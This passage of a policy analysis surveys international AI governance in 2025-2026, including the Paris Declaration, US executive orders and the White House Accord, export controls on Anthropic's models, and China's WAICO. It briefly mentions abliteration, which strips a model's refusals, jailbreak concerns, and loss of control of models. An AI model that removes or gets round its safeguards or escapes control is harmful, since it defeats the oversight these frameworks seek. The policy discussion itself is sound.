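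Participants in the private discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarised thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums. They partly credited Bengio's report and the UN panel's, which both cover job disruption, biological risks and threats to individual autonomy. This convergence is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because the same people wrote or advised on several of the texts. Bengio had a leading role in both reports and took part in the Singapore conference and the Dialogues. The findings may well be right, but a government that distrusts one of these documents has little reason to treat another as independent confirmation.

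### The Network of safety institutes

Safety institutes have to turn broad agreement about risks into tests that different countries can repeat. At the Seoul summit, governments promised to cooperate on this, and the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

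In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the members adopted the Network's current name, which refers to measurement and evaluation instead of safety. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said the new focus reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a move towards rigorous, comparable evaluation methods and away from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks.

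The new name also followed a political trend, as the headline *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) indicates. Earlier that year, Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the Trump administration had removed "safety" from the American institute's name. NIST, the American standards agency, later dropped the word from the name of a consortium that had brought together more than 280 organisations. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, the consortium will now work on adoption and innovation as well as measurement, although one of its six task groups still deals with chemical and biological security.

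Dropping the word "safety" probably made it easier for the American government to stay in the Network. The British institute still addresses the subject, and now warns about loss of control more openly than most governments do. But "measurement" is a more modest aim than "safety", because members can agree on how to run a test without agreeing on what result should keep a model off the market.

The Network's output so far fits the modest aim. Its members have tested models jointly and published a document on best practice, and they met in Seoul in July 2026 to keep working on it, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Some pairs of members go further. Under a partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026, their institutes will share information on frontier risks, collaborate on technical standards,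 and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (UK Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026).

China has never belonged to the Network. Chinese institutions launched a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025. One reason to limit the Network to friendly states is that tests for cyberattacks and biological weapons produce results that governments don't want to show a rival. But excluding Chinese institutes gives them no say in methods that other countries may later want to apply to Chinese models. Beijing could then dismiss those methods as Western standards, whatever their scientific quality.

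### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and representatives of the UN and the OECD took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). The resulting declaration closely follows the incremental plan. It builds on earlier efforts, including the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control, and its signatories include both heads of government and chief executives.

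The official text, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), contains three main commitments:

- Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. It will cover misuse, especially in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as loss of control. They will publish the findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and create a public repository for them.
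- Everyone involved in AI will take responsibility according to their role, and developers will comply with the safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise.
- The signatories will share information about serious incidents and develop early-warning systems, building on existing arrangements such as those for cybersecurity.

According to the text, the Network can help make evaluation methods and results more comparable, and more accessible to countries in different regions.

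Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to having mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Internal use matters because a model can cause damage before its developer has sold it. Inside the company, developers are to monitor for new capabilities, test their models rigorously and protect researchers who report problems.

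Other passages are looser. Developers will support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company that gives outsiders little access today could claim that it already complies. The promise of "strict compliance" with safety standards adds little in a country whose authorities have not set or recognised any.

The text's commitments on open-weight models are also cautious. Developers acknowledge the risk that people will remove a model's safeguards, for example through abliteration, which alters the model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. Developers don't promise to prevent this, and the duty to shut models down does not cover downloaded copies.

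The governments' firmest promise is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for reporting systemic risks. They only "recognize the need" for clear law on liability for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The signatories will explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help with incidents. The repository may be the easiest promise for outsiders to check, since they will be able to see whether it exists and which companies have put results in it.

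The Dutch copy of the declaration lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) reported that the Canadian list named only six of these states, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but included a tenth company, Sakana AI, and four civil-society organisations. The declaration was open to new signatories, so the lists may date from different times, though that wouldn't explain why Sakana is missing from the Dutch one.

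Four of the nine states (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) were not original signatories of the Call for Control seven weeks earlier. This gives the incremental view some support, because governments that had not backed a new international institution were willing to back common tests. But the group is less than half the size of the group that signed the Call, and it consists of the governments whose leaders were with Macron at the meeting.

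The absences are more serious. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted. No Chinese developer is on either list. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan pointed out that no official EU representative took part, although the EU makes the common rules for three of the signatory states. Macron wrote after the meeting that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026), but the American government had made none in writing.

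The list of companies is also less impressive than its length suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic develop some of the world's most capable models, but Synthesia makes AI video, Black Forest Labs is known for image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other people's models.

Libnanews reported that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he did not object to anything in the statement. But he said that without regulators to follow up "it will never work", because voluntary standards had failed before. A supporter of the incremental approach could accept most of this criticism and still value the declaration, as long as the signatories later write some of it into law,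 which nothing in the text obliges them to do.

### What leverage middle powers have

A coalition without the United States and China cannot give orders to most of the important AI companies. American and Chinese developers answer first to their own country's laws, and each government can shield its own companies. Supporters of the coalition reply that middle powers have things these companies and governments want, including customers, parts for the chip industry, expertise in testing, and invitations to the meetings where leaders make decisions.

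Access to markets is the most direct of these. An American company that wants to sell in the EU has to comply with the AI Act there, even if the US government objects. The company may then apply the same procedures everywhere because maintaining two sets is expensive, or it may release a product late in Europe or sell a different version there. Market access gives a government much less influence over open-weight models and over models that a developer uses only internally. AI that improves itself would probably first appear in such internal use.

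Middle powers could make a stronger threat through the chip supply chain, but it would be harder to use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which manufacturers need for leading AI chips. In theory, the Netherlands could make exports conditional on safety rules. But the machines contain American technology, and the Dutch government has restricted their sale to China partly under American pressure. In June 2026 the Netherlands, Germany and the EU were among ten new partners in Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips and other technology. Tanner and colleagues put its membership at 24. They describe a joint statement from the same summit, signed by the United States and 34 other countries, as favouring growth. Middle powers have begun to organise their position in the supply chain around American priorities, so they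 could more plausibly use it with Washington against China than against American developers.

Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute. The American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries and said it would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Governments with no testers of their own may adopt British methods, and developers may want a respected institute to examine their models. But Burnham "asked" companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), and testers who depend on a company's consent have to be careful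 about how they use a bad result.

Money could reduce this dependence. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Bengio and co-authors at European research centres, proposes that states pool their computing infrastructure, data and talent. A coalition with its own frontier developer could regulate it directly and would have something to offer in negotiations. But the coalition would start from a weak position, because little of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China. Governments that own or finance a developer may also become less eager to restrain it. Around the time Canada signed the Paris Declaration, it announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the declaration's corporate signatories.

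Middle powers can also bring absent governments into the discussions. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, has discussed a "technology stability" board with other leaders. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That board coordinates financial regulators but cannot bind them, and its members include the United States and China. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister pointed to domestic legislation.

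Burnham has a firmer opportunity in Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, since the United States and China are both members. He wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead on such guardrails but needs both countries to take part.

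Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027. The G20 also works by consensus, so the compact would need the agreement of Donald Trump, who wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

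## The United States' case for national control and voluntary agreements

Donald Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that advanced AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements", according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and said the United States would not allow it. A day earlier Canada's Mark Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk", as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reported. Both leaders agree that someone has to manage the risks, but Trump thinks each government should do so at home, and that his own should work with its companies to do it.

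The administration's main argument is that heavy regulation could slow the United States down. Trump's executive order of June 2026 opens by saying that the country leads in AI because of its industry's talent and because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). He has also warned that far-reaching international governance could hold the country back in its race with China. His administration called its 2025 strategy *Winning the Race*, according to the policy archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

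It is hard to know how much of the American lead in AI comes from light regulation. The country also led while President Biden's reporting requirement was in force, but that requirement was a small burden, so this offers little evidence of what stricter rules would do.

A second argument is that national control lets the United States write the rules. Trump promised in the June order to strengthen "both our national security and our global AI dominance", and seems to regard the two as inseparable. A government whose companies build the leading models can decide how to test them and who may use them first. In a world body, other countries could outvote it, as they did over the UN's scientific panel. This argument holds only while American companies lead, and national control offers little protection against a dangerous model from a developer outside US jurisdiction.

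The administration also holds that cooperation with industry is better for security than regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised this approach in September. If a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the government wants banks, hospitals and utilities to use it for defence before attackers get anything similar, which requires the developer's help.

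### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after abruptly postponing a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Most of it deals with protecting computer systems. The section on frontier models sets up a voluntary arrangement:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified benchmarks of their advanced cyber capabilities.
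- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition.
- The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that early access helps to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore precede the first limited release, which may come well before a public launch. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The section ends with a rule that it must not be read as authorising a compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step.

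The definition depends on cyber capabilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also sets no test result that would stop a release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order's only stated purpose for evaluating a model during the 30 days is to establish whether the model is covered. The arrangement makes more sense as a head start for defenders. In another section, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators can work together to find software flaws and distribute patches.

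Officials presented the resulting review framework to companies in August but did not publish it. Only the participants, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, know the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, but the threshold could be public. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* proposes a public screen based on computing power or capabilities, with the detailed tests still classified, and compares it to the published processor speeds used in hardware export controls. Secrecy also limits the framework's influence abroad, because other governments can't adopt or recognise a standard they haven't seen.

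### The testing agreements and the White House Accord

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has its own agreements with developers. Those announced in May 2026 allow it to evaluate models before public release, assess them afterwards and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall had recently replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee who left after four days as CAISI's director, reportedly under pressure.

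CAISI's agreements are closer to the testing that safety institutes do elsewhere than the executive order is. But the order gives the lead to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, while CAISI's parent body, NIST, is only consulted. Tanner and colleagues found it unclear whether the two systems would connect. A developer could end up giving the same model to two sets of officials with different questions.

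The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026, covers more kinds of risk. Its title uses the administration's new name for AI. Trump's order of the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" where the law permits, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

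The six companies that signed are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and executives from AMD and Palantir attended the meeting but didn't sign. Microsoft is still part of the American system because it takes part in CAISI's testing and in the secret review framework.

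The one-page accord has four layers of control. A company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure they do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks whether this monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

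The outside audit is the most substantial of these promises, but its value depends on the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards, which might reduce the problem.

In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force is supposed to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

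On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) listed the dates they set, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, but the companies only "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. The companies also agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, as Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reported. The meeting added detail to September's policy, which remained voluntary.

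### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

Abroad, the administration has put more work into supply chains than into rules for models. Its main project is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to cover rare earths as well as chips. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel joined the United States in signing the non-binding founding declaration. According to VOA (2026), the State Department said the initiative would reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries.

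The pro-growth statement from the June 2026 summit in Washington is called the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. According to Tanner and colleagues, the State Department offered funding after the summit and expects to give three projects between $1 million and $50 million each. It also expects to build a system that records where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and speeds trusted shipments through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports.

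In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The ten countries called for coordinated action against economic coercion, supply disruptions and "non-market policies and practices". They also agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technologies that could threaten national security, and set out a shared approach to protecting ports, energy, communications and computer networks.

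These measures all concern what goes into an AI system or the infrastructure around it. VOA's account of the declaration mentions no tests for models, no capability thresholds and no duty to report that a model has escaped its developer's control. Some of the measures could still make AI safer. For example, if the partners made models harder to steal, fewer criminals or hostile states would have copies without safeguards. But a developer could satisfy every supply-chain requirement and still release a model that helps people make weapons.

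These agreements could eventually include safety conditions, as Belfield's proposed chip agreement would. Pax Silica already includes several of the governments that would have to enforce those conditions, but so far the group has focused on economic security.

Joining an American supply-chain agreement doesn't commit a government to Trump's view of international rules. Five of the nine partners in the San Francisco Declaration had recently supported other approaches. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the Call for Control, and Britain and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. China took the agreement as a sign of division. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said Beijing opposed "closed, exclusive groupings" in the sector.

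### Whether voluntary terms can restrain a company

Trump called the White House Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". The accord is not legally enforceable, and a company that misses one of the December dates will face no penalty under it. Trump told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Critics object that companies shouldn't be policing themselves.

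Defenders of the accord reasonably reply that companies can start work within months, whereas a statute might take years, and that the text allows some of its measures to become law or regulation later. If the auditors find methods that work in practice, legislators can copy them. But if each company chooses an easy audit, the accord may help the industry argue that legislation is unnecessary.

A US government request can also have the effect of an order. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited access to a small group of vetted partners, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but objected to "the government picking the customers", a kind of official discretion that a published law would limit.

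The government has other ways to put pressure on developers, though it doesn't always use them for safety. In a memorandum of 5 June, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products, Tanner and colleagues report. In March, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation that officials generally reserve for firms linked to foreign adversaries. A federal judge suspended the designation while Anthropic's lawsuit continued, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). A developer under such pressure has good reason to agree to a voluntary test, but it also has a reason to drop its own safety restrictions if officials dislike them.

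Criminal law also provides some enforcement. Trump's June order told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. In November, the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate such work, as the law firm Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains. Prosecution suits deliberate misuse, but it is less clear what prosecutors could do when an AI agent breaks into a system nobody told it to attack.

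### The restriction on Anthropic's models

The administration can be much more forceful when it uses export controls. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed the order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had not released Mythos 5 widely because it was so capable at hacking, and Fable 5 was the public version. Foreign nationals now needed an export licence to use either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic.

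Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to make sure it complied. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that Amazon and other companies had warned the government about jailbreaks, ways of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the government had misunderstood a possible jailbreak of Fable 5.

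On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and access to Fable 5 began to return the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. Mythos 5 came back only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway, so allies did not regain access on the same terms as Americans.

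The Commerce Department did not breach the June order. Trump had ruled out only interpreting one section as authorizing licensing, and had left agencies' existing legal powers unchanged. But this distinction made no difference to customers in Berlin or Tokyo, because one government had still decided, without a vote or a treaty, whether people in every other country could use the models.

A government that believed a model could give attackers a dangerous tool might reasonably stop access while it checked. The interruption was short, at less than three weeks, and few customers can have relied on either model because both were new. Restricting access by nationality is harder to defend, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American user. The same order against a model that foreign hospitals or banks had used for years would do far more damage.

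Cameron Kerry of Brookings argued in the title of a July commentary that the embargo "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. The Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June offers some evidence against this, since the EU, Germany and the Netherlands joined even though the controls were in force. They may have judged the episode minor or felt that they had no better supplier. The second explanation would support Kerry's concern about dependence and conflict with the initiative's aim of protecting countries from that kind of pressure.

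### Congress and the states

Members of Congress have proposed legal requirements where the administration has so far relied on voluntary measures. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press, which also describes a separate bill on reporting AI incidents. If Congress passed the Act, American developers would have legal duties in some of the areas the Accord covers, and a future government could present those duties to other countries as a model.

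States can also regulate companies operating within their borders, so it is hard for the federal government to promise industry one set of light rules. The Justice Department's task force will advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation" and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits over AI, which could include challenges to state laws.

Some companies want safety frameworks to have a firmer legal basis than the executive branch can provide. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, responded to the June order by saying that safety frameworks should continue to develop through "democratic institutions". A president can end a framework that rests on an executive order at any time, as Trump did with Biden's.

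## China's case for a new organisation open to developing countries

The Chinese government has argued since 2023 that a few powerful countries could use safety or security as a reason to keep advanced AI from everyone else. The American restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 gave China a concrete example. China proposes treating AI as a public good instead. It says people should keep control of the technology, every state should have a say in governing it, and poorer countries should get help to use it.

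In November 2026, the state-run newspaper Economic Daily (2026) wrote that AI governance was fragmented, lagged behind the technology and left developing countries badly under-represented. The complaint about representation has some basis. For example, the founding members of the Network of safety institutes included one African country, Kenya, and none from Latin America. The complaint applies less to the UN, because all 193 member states could attend the Global Dialogue.

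China also has its own interests. American export controls limit its access to advanced chips, so it would benefit from a rule against withholding technology. It also has AI products to sell. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) put the value of China's core AI industries in 2025 at more than 1.2 trillion yuan, about $175 billion. These interests help to explain why Beijing has put so much effort into the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

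### From an initiative to an organisation

President Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It holds that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, as well as unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. On safety, it calls for AI that stays under human control and for testing based on risk.

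Governments broadly agree that developing countries should have wider access to AI. In July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, with American support. Countries still disagree about which institution should lead capacity-building and what poorer countries should have access to.

On 26 July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, and the government published a Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Only one of the plan's 13 points is mainly about safety, and it recommends risk testing and sharing information about threats. Most of the others deal with development, including infrastructure, data, energy and the use of AI in industry. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the proposed organisation as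 a response to the global South's call to close the digital divide.

Xi took up the proposal at the Asia-Pacific summit that autumn. He said the new body could develop international rules as well as cooperation, and could make AI a "public good for the international community", according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that no country had formally announced its membership before the signing ceremony, almost a year after Li's speech.

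### The founding agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in the city, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. WAICO is to follow the purposes of the UN Charter, promote cooperation and global governance, and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

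*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, lists WAICO's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. WAICO will also promote "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. The Kazakh legal news site Zakon.kz (2026) adds that members will develop common approaches to safety for civilian purposes only.

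The plans for WAICO's work are more revealing than its stated aims. Xinhua, in a dispatch on the organisation's future work (2026), described three areas:

- Members will give priority to building capacity in developing countries, through training, technical cooperation, joint research and exchanges on policy.
- WAICO will match countries that need AI products or expertise with those that can supply them, and encourage members to build open-source systems together.
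- It will support the UN's role in AI and help to carry out the Global Digital Compact and the UN's development goals.

None of these is about testing frontier models, setting capability thresholds or reporting incidents. Xinhua also assured governments that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on their AI development. That wording allows some constraints, but a government could call almost any safety duty unnecessary.

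Alongside the launch, Xi pledged that over five years China would provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries and help put its Mazu early-warning system for severe weather into use in 30 countries. China will also set up cooperation centres with regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). The training places come to 1,000 a year, an average of seven or eight for each of the more than 130 members of the Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. That could make a difference to a small ministry but wouldn't be enough to give a country an AI industry.

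The agreement covers WAICO's organs, decision-making procedures and membership terms, but the official summaries do not describe the voting rule. If each state had one vote, the other members could outvote China. A consensus rule would give every member a veto, and votes weighted by financial contribution would probably favour China.

It is also unclear whether the agreement is in force. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published by Beijing Daily (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first member to ratify and there were now 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai (2026). Russia's government has since accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Tatar-inform (2026), a regional Russian news agency. Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business site,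 says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. A treaty with this many founding members usually needs more than two ratifications to take effect.

### Why a government might put capacity first

Beijing's priorities seem popular with governments. In the UN's consultation before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. Tanner and colleagues report that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

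This ranking puts safety second, but governments may still consider it important. The summary also combines the responses of rich and poor governments. But most UN members are developing countries, and a government with no frontier developer to regulate would understandably prefer capacity-building.

Such a government has little influence over how a company in California or Hangzhou trains its next model. It can't order a test or stop a release, and it may have few officials who could interpret the results. It has more control over whether its own hospitals and schools can use AI. The benefits it is missing are also more certain than a catastrophe, which other countries would have to prevent in any case.

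Iraq made a similar case on behalf of the G77 and China in August 2025, when the General Assembly set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Its representative said that AI could transform public services, education and health, but only if access was fair and gaps between countries did not widen. He called for developing countries to participate fully in shaping the rules, according to a Xinhua report carried by Huanqiu (2025). The African Union's Continental AI Strategy of 2024 also lists harnessing AI's benefits and building capabilities ahead of minimising risks. India's New Delhi summit had a similar emphasis.

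Building capacity can also help a country work on AI safety, because it needs trained people to test models, investigate incidents and negotiate standards. The UN panel traced the divide between countries partly to their unequal ability to influence how AI develops, which depends on talent and the capacity to govern as well as infrastructure. A government that ranks capacity-building first may therefore be asking for the means to deal with safety later.

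Countries that put off safety work may be harmed before they get to it. A country that adopts AI quickly without learning to test it becomes more exposed to faulty systems, and states with weak computer security may suffer most from AI-assisted attacks. The kind of training therefore matters, because a course on using AI in farming, though useful, doesn't teach people how to test whether a model is dangerous.

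Beijing's warning about withheld technology also has limits, because a developer has a legitimate reason to restrict access to a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer networks, and any government might want it to. The stronger complaint is about who makes that decision, since other governments had no procedure for challenging the American restriction in June or asking for exceptions.

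### Which states signed what

The 29 original signatories, as listed by the Russian outlet 360.ru (2026), include ten African countries: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia. Twelve are in Asia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. The others are Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela.

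Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Viet Nam. These 37 countries do not include India or any member of the EU or the G7.

Countries do not seem to divide neatly into two camps. The table lists twelve states that have signed at least two of four agreements: the WAICO agreement, the Call for Control, the Paris Declaration and the American-led Pax Silica declaration on supply chains.

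| State | WAICO agreement | Call for Control | Paris Declaration | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Netherlands | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | | |
| South Africa | Yes | Yes | | |
| Australia | | Yes | | Yes |
| Germany | | Yes | | Yes |
| Singapore | | Yes | | Yes |
| Bahrain | | Yes | Yes | |
| Canada | | Yes | Yes | |
| Finland | | Yes | Yes | |
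| Norway | | Yes | Yes | |
| Japan | | | Yes | Yes |

The true overlap is probably larger than the table shows. The Pax Silica column covers only the six founding signatories and the ten partners that joined in June 2026, out of 24 in total, so a state with a blank there may still have joined.

None of the nine states on the Dutch copy of the Paris Declaration is a known member of WAICO, and Kazakhstan is the only country in the table that belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica. But WAICO members signed the Call for Control alongside American allies. Kenya has joined WAICO, which China leads, and also helped to found the Network of safety institutes, which excludes China.

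Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica at the Washington summit on 25 and 26 June 2026. Three weeks later its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai, where President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev praised China's leadership and said WAICO could become a leading international institution for AI. In September, Kazakhstan backed the Call for Control.

These choices are compatible because each arrangement offers Kazakhstan something different and none requires it to leave the others. Kazakhstan's stated reasons for joining WAICO were access to other countries' best practice, greater AI capacity and a smaller technological gap, according to Zakon.kz. Pax Silica offers Kazakhstan, a mining country, a place in American-led supply chains for chips and minerals. The Call gives it a voice on frontier safety without binding duties. Xinhua said that WAICO members could continue to cooperate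 with outsiders.

Kazakhstan also has good reasons to stay on good terms with everyone. It has long borders with Russia and China, and all three belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a regional security group. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* reproduces a declaration on AI cooperation by the leaders of nine member states, including Kazakhstan. India is also a member but is not one of the nine. It wants many of the same things for developing countries as China does, but has so far pursued them without joining a Chinese-led organisation.

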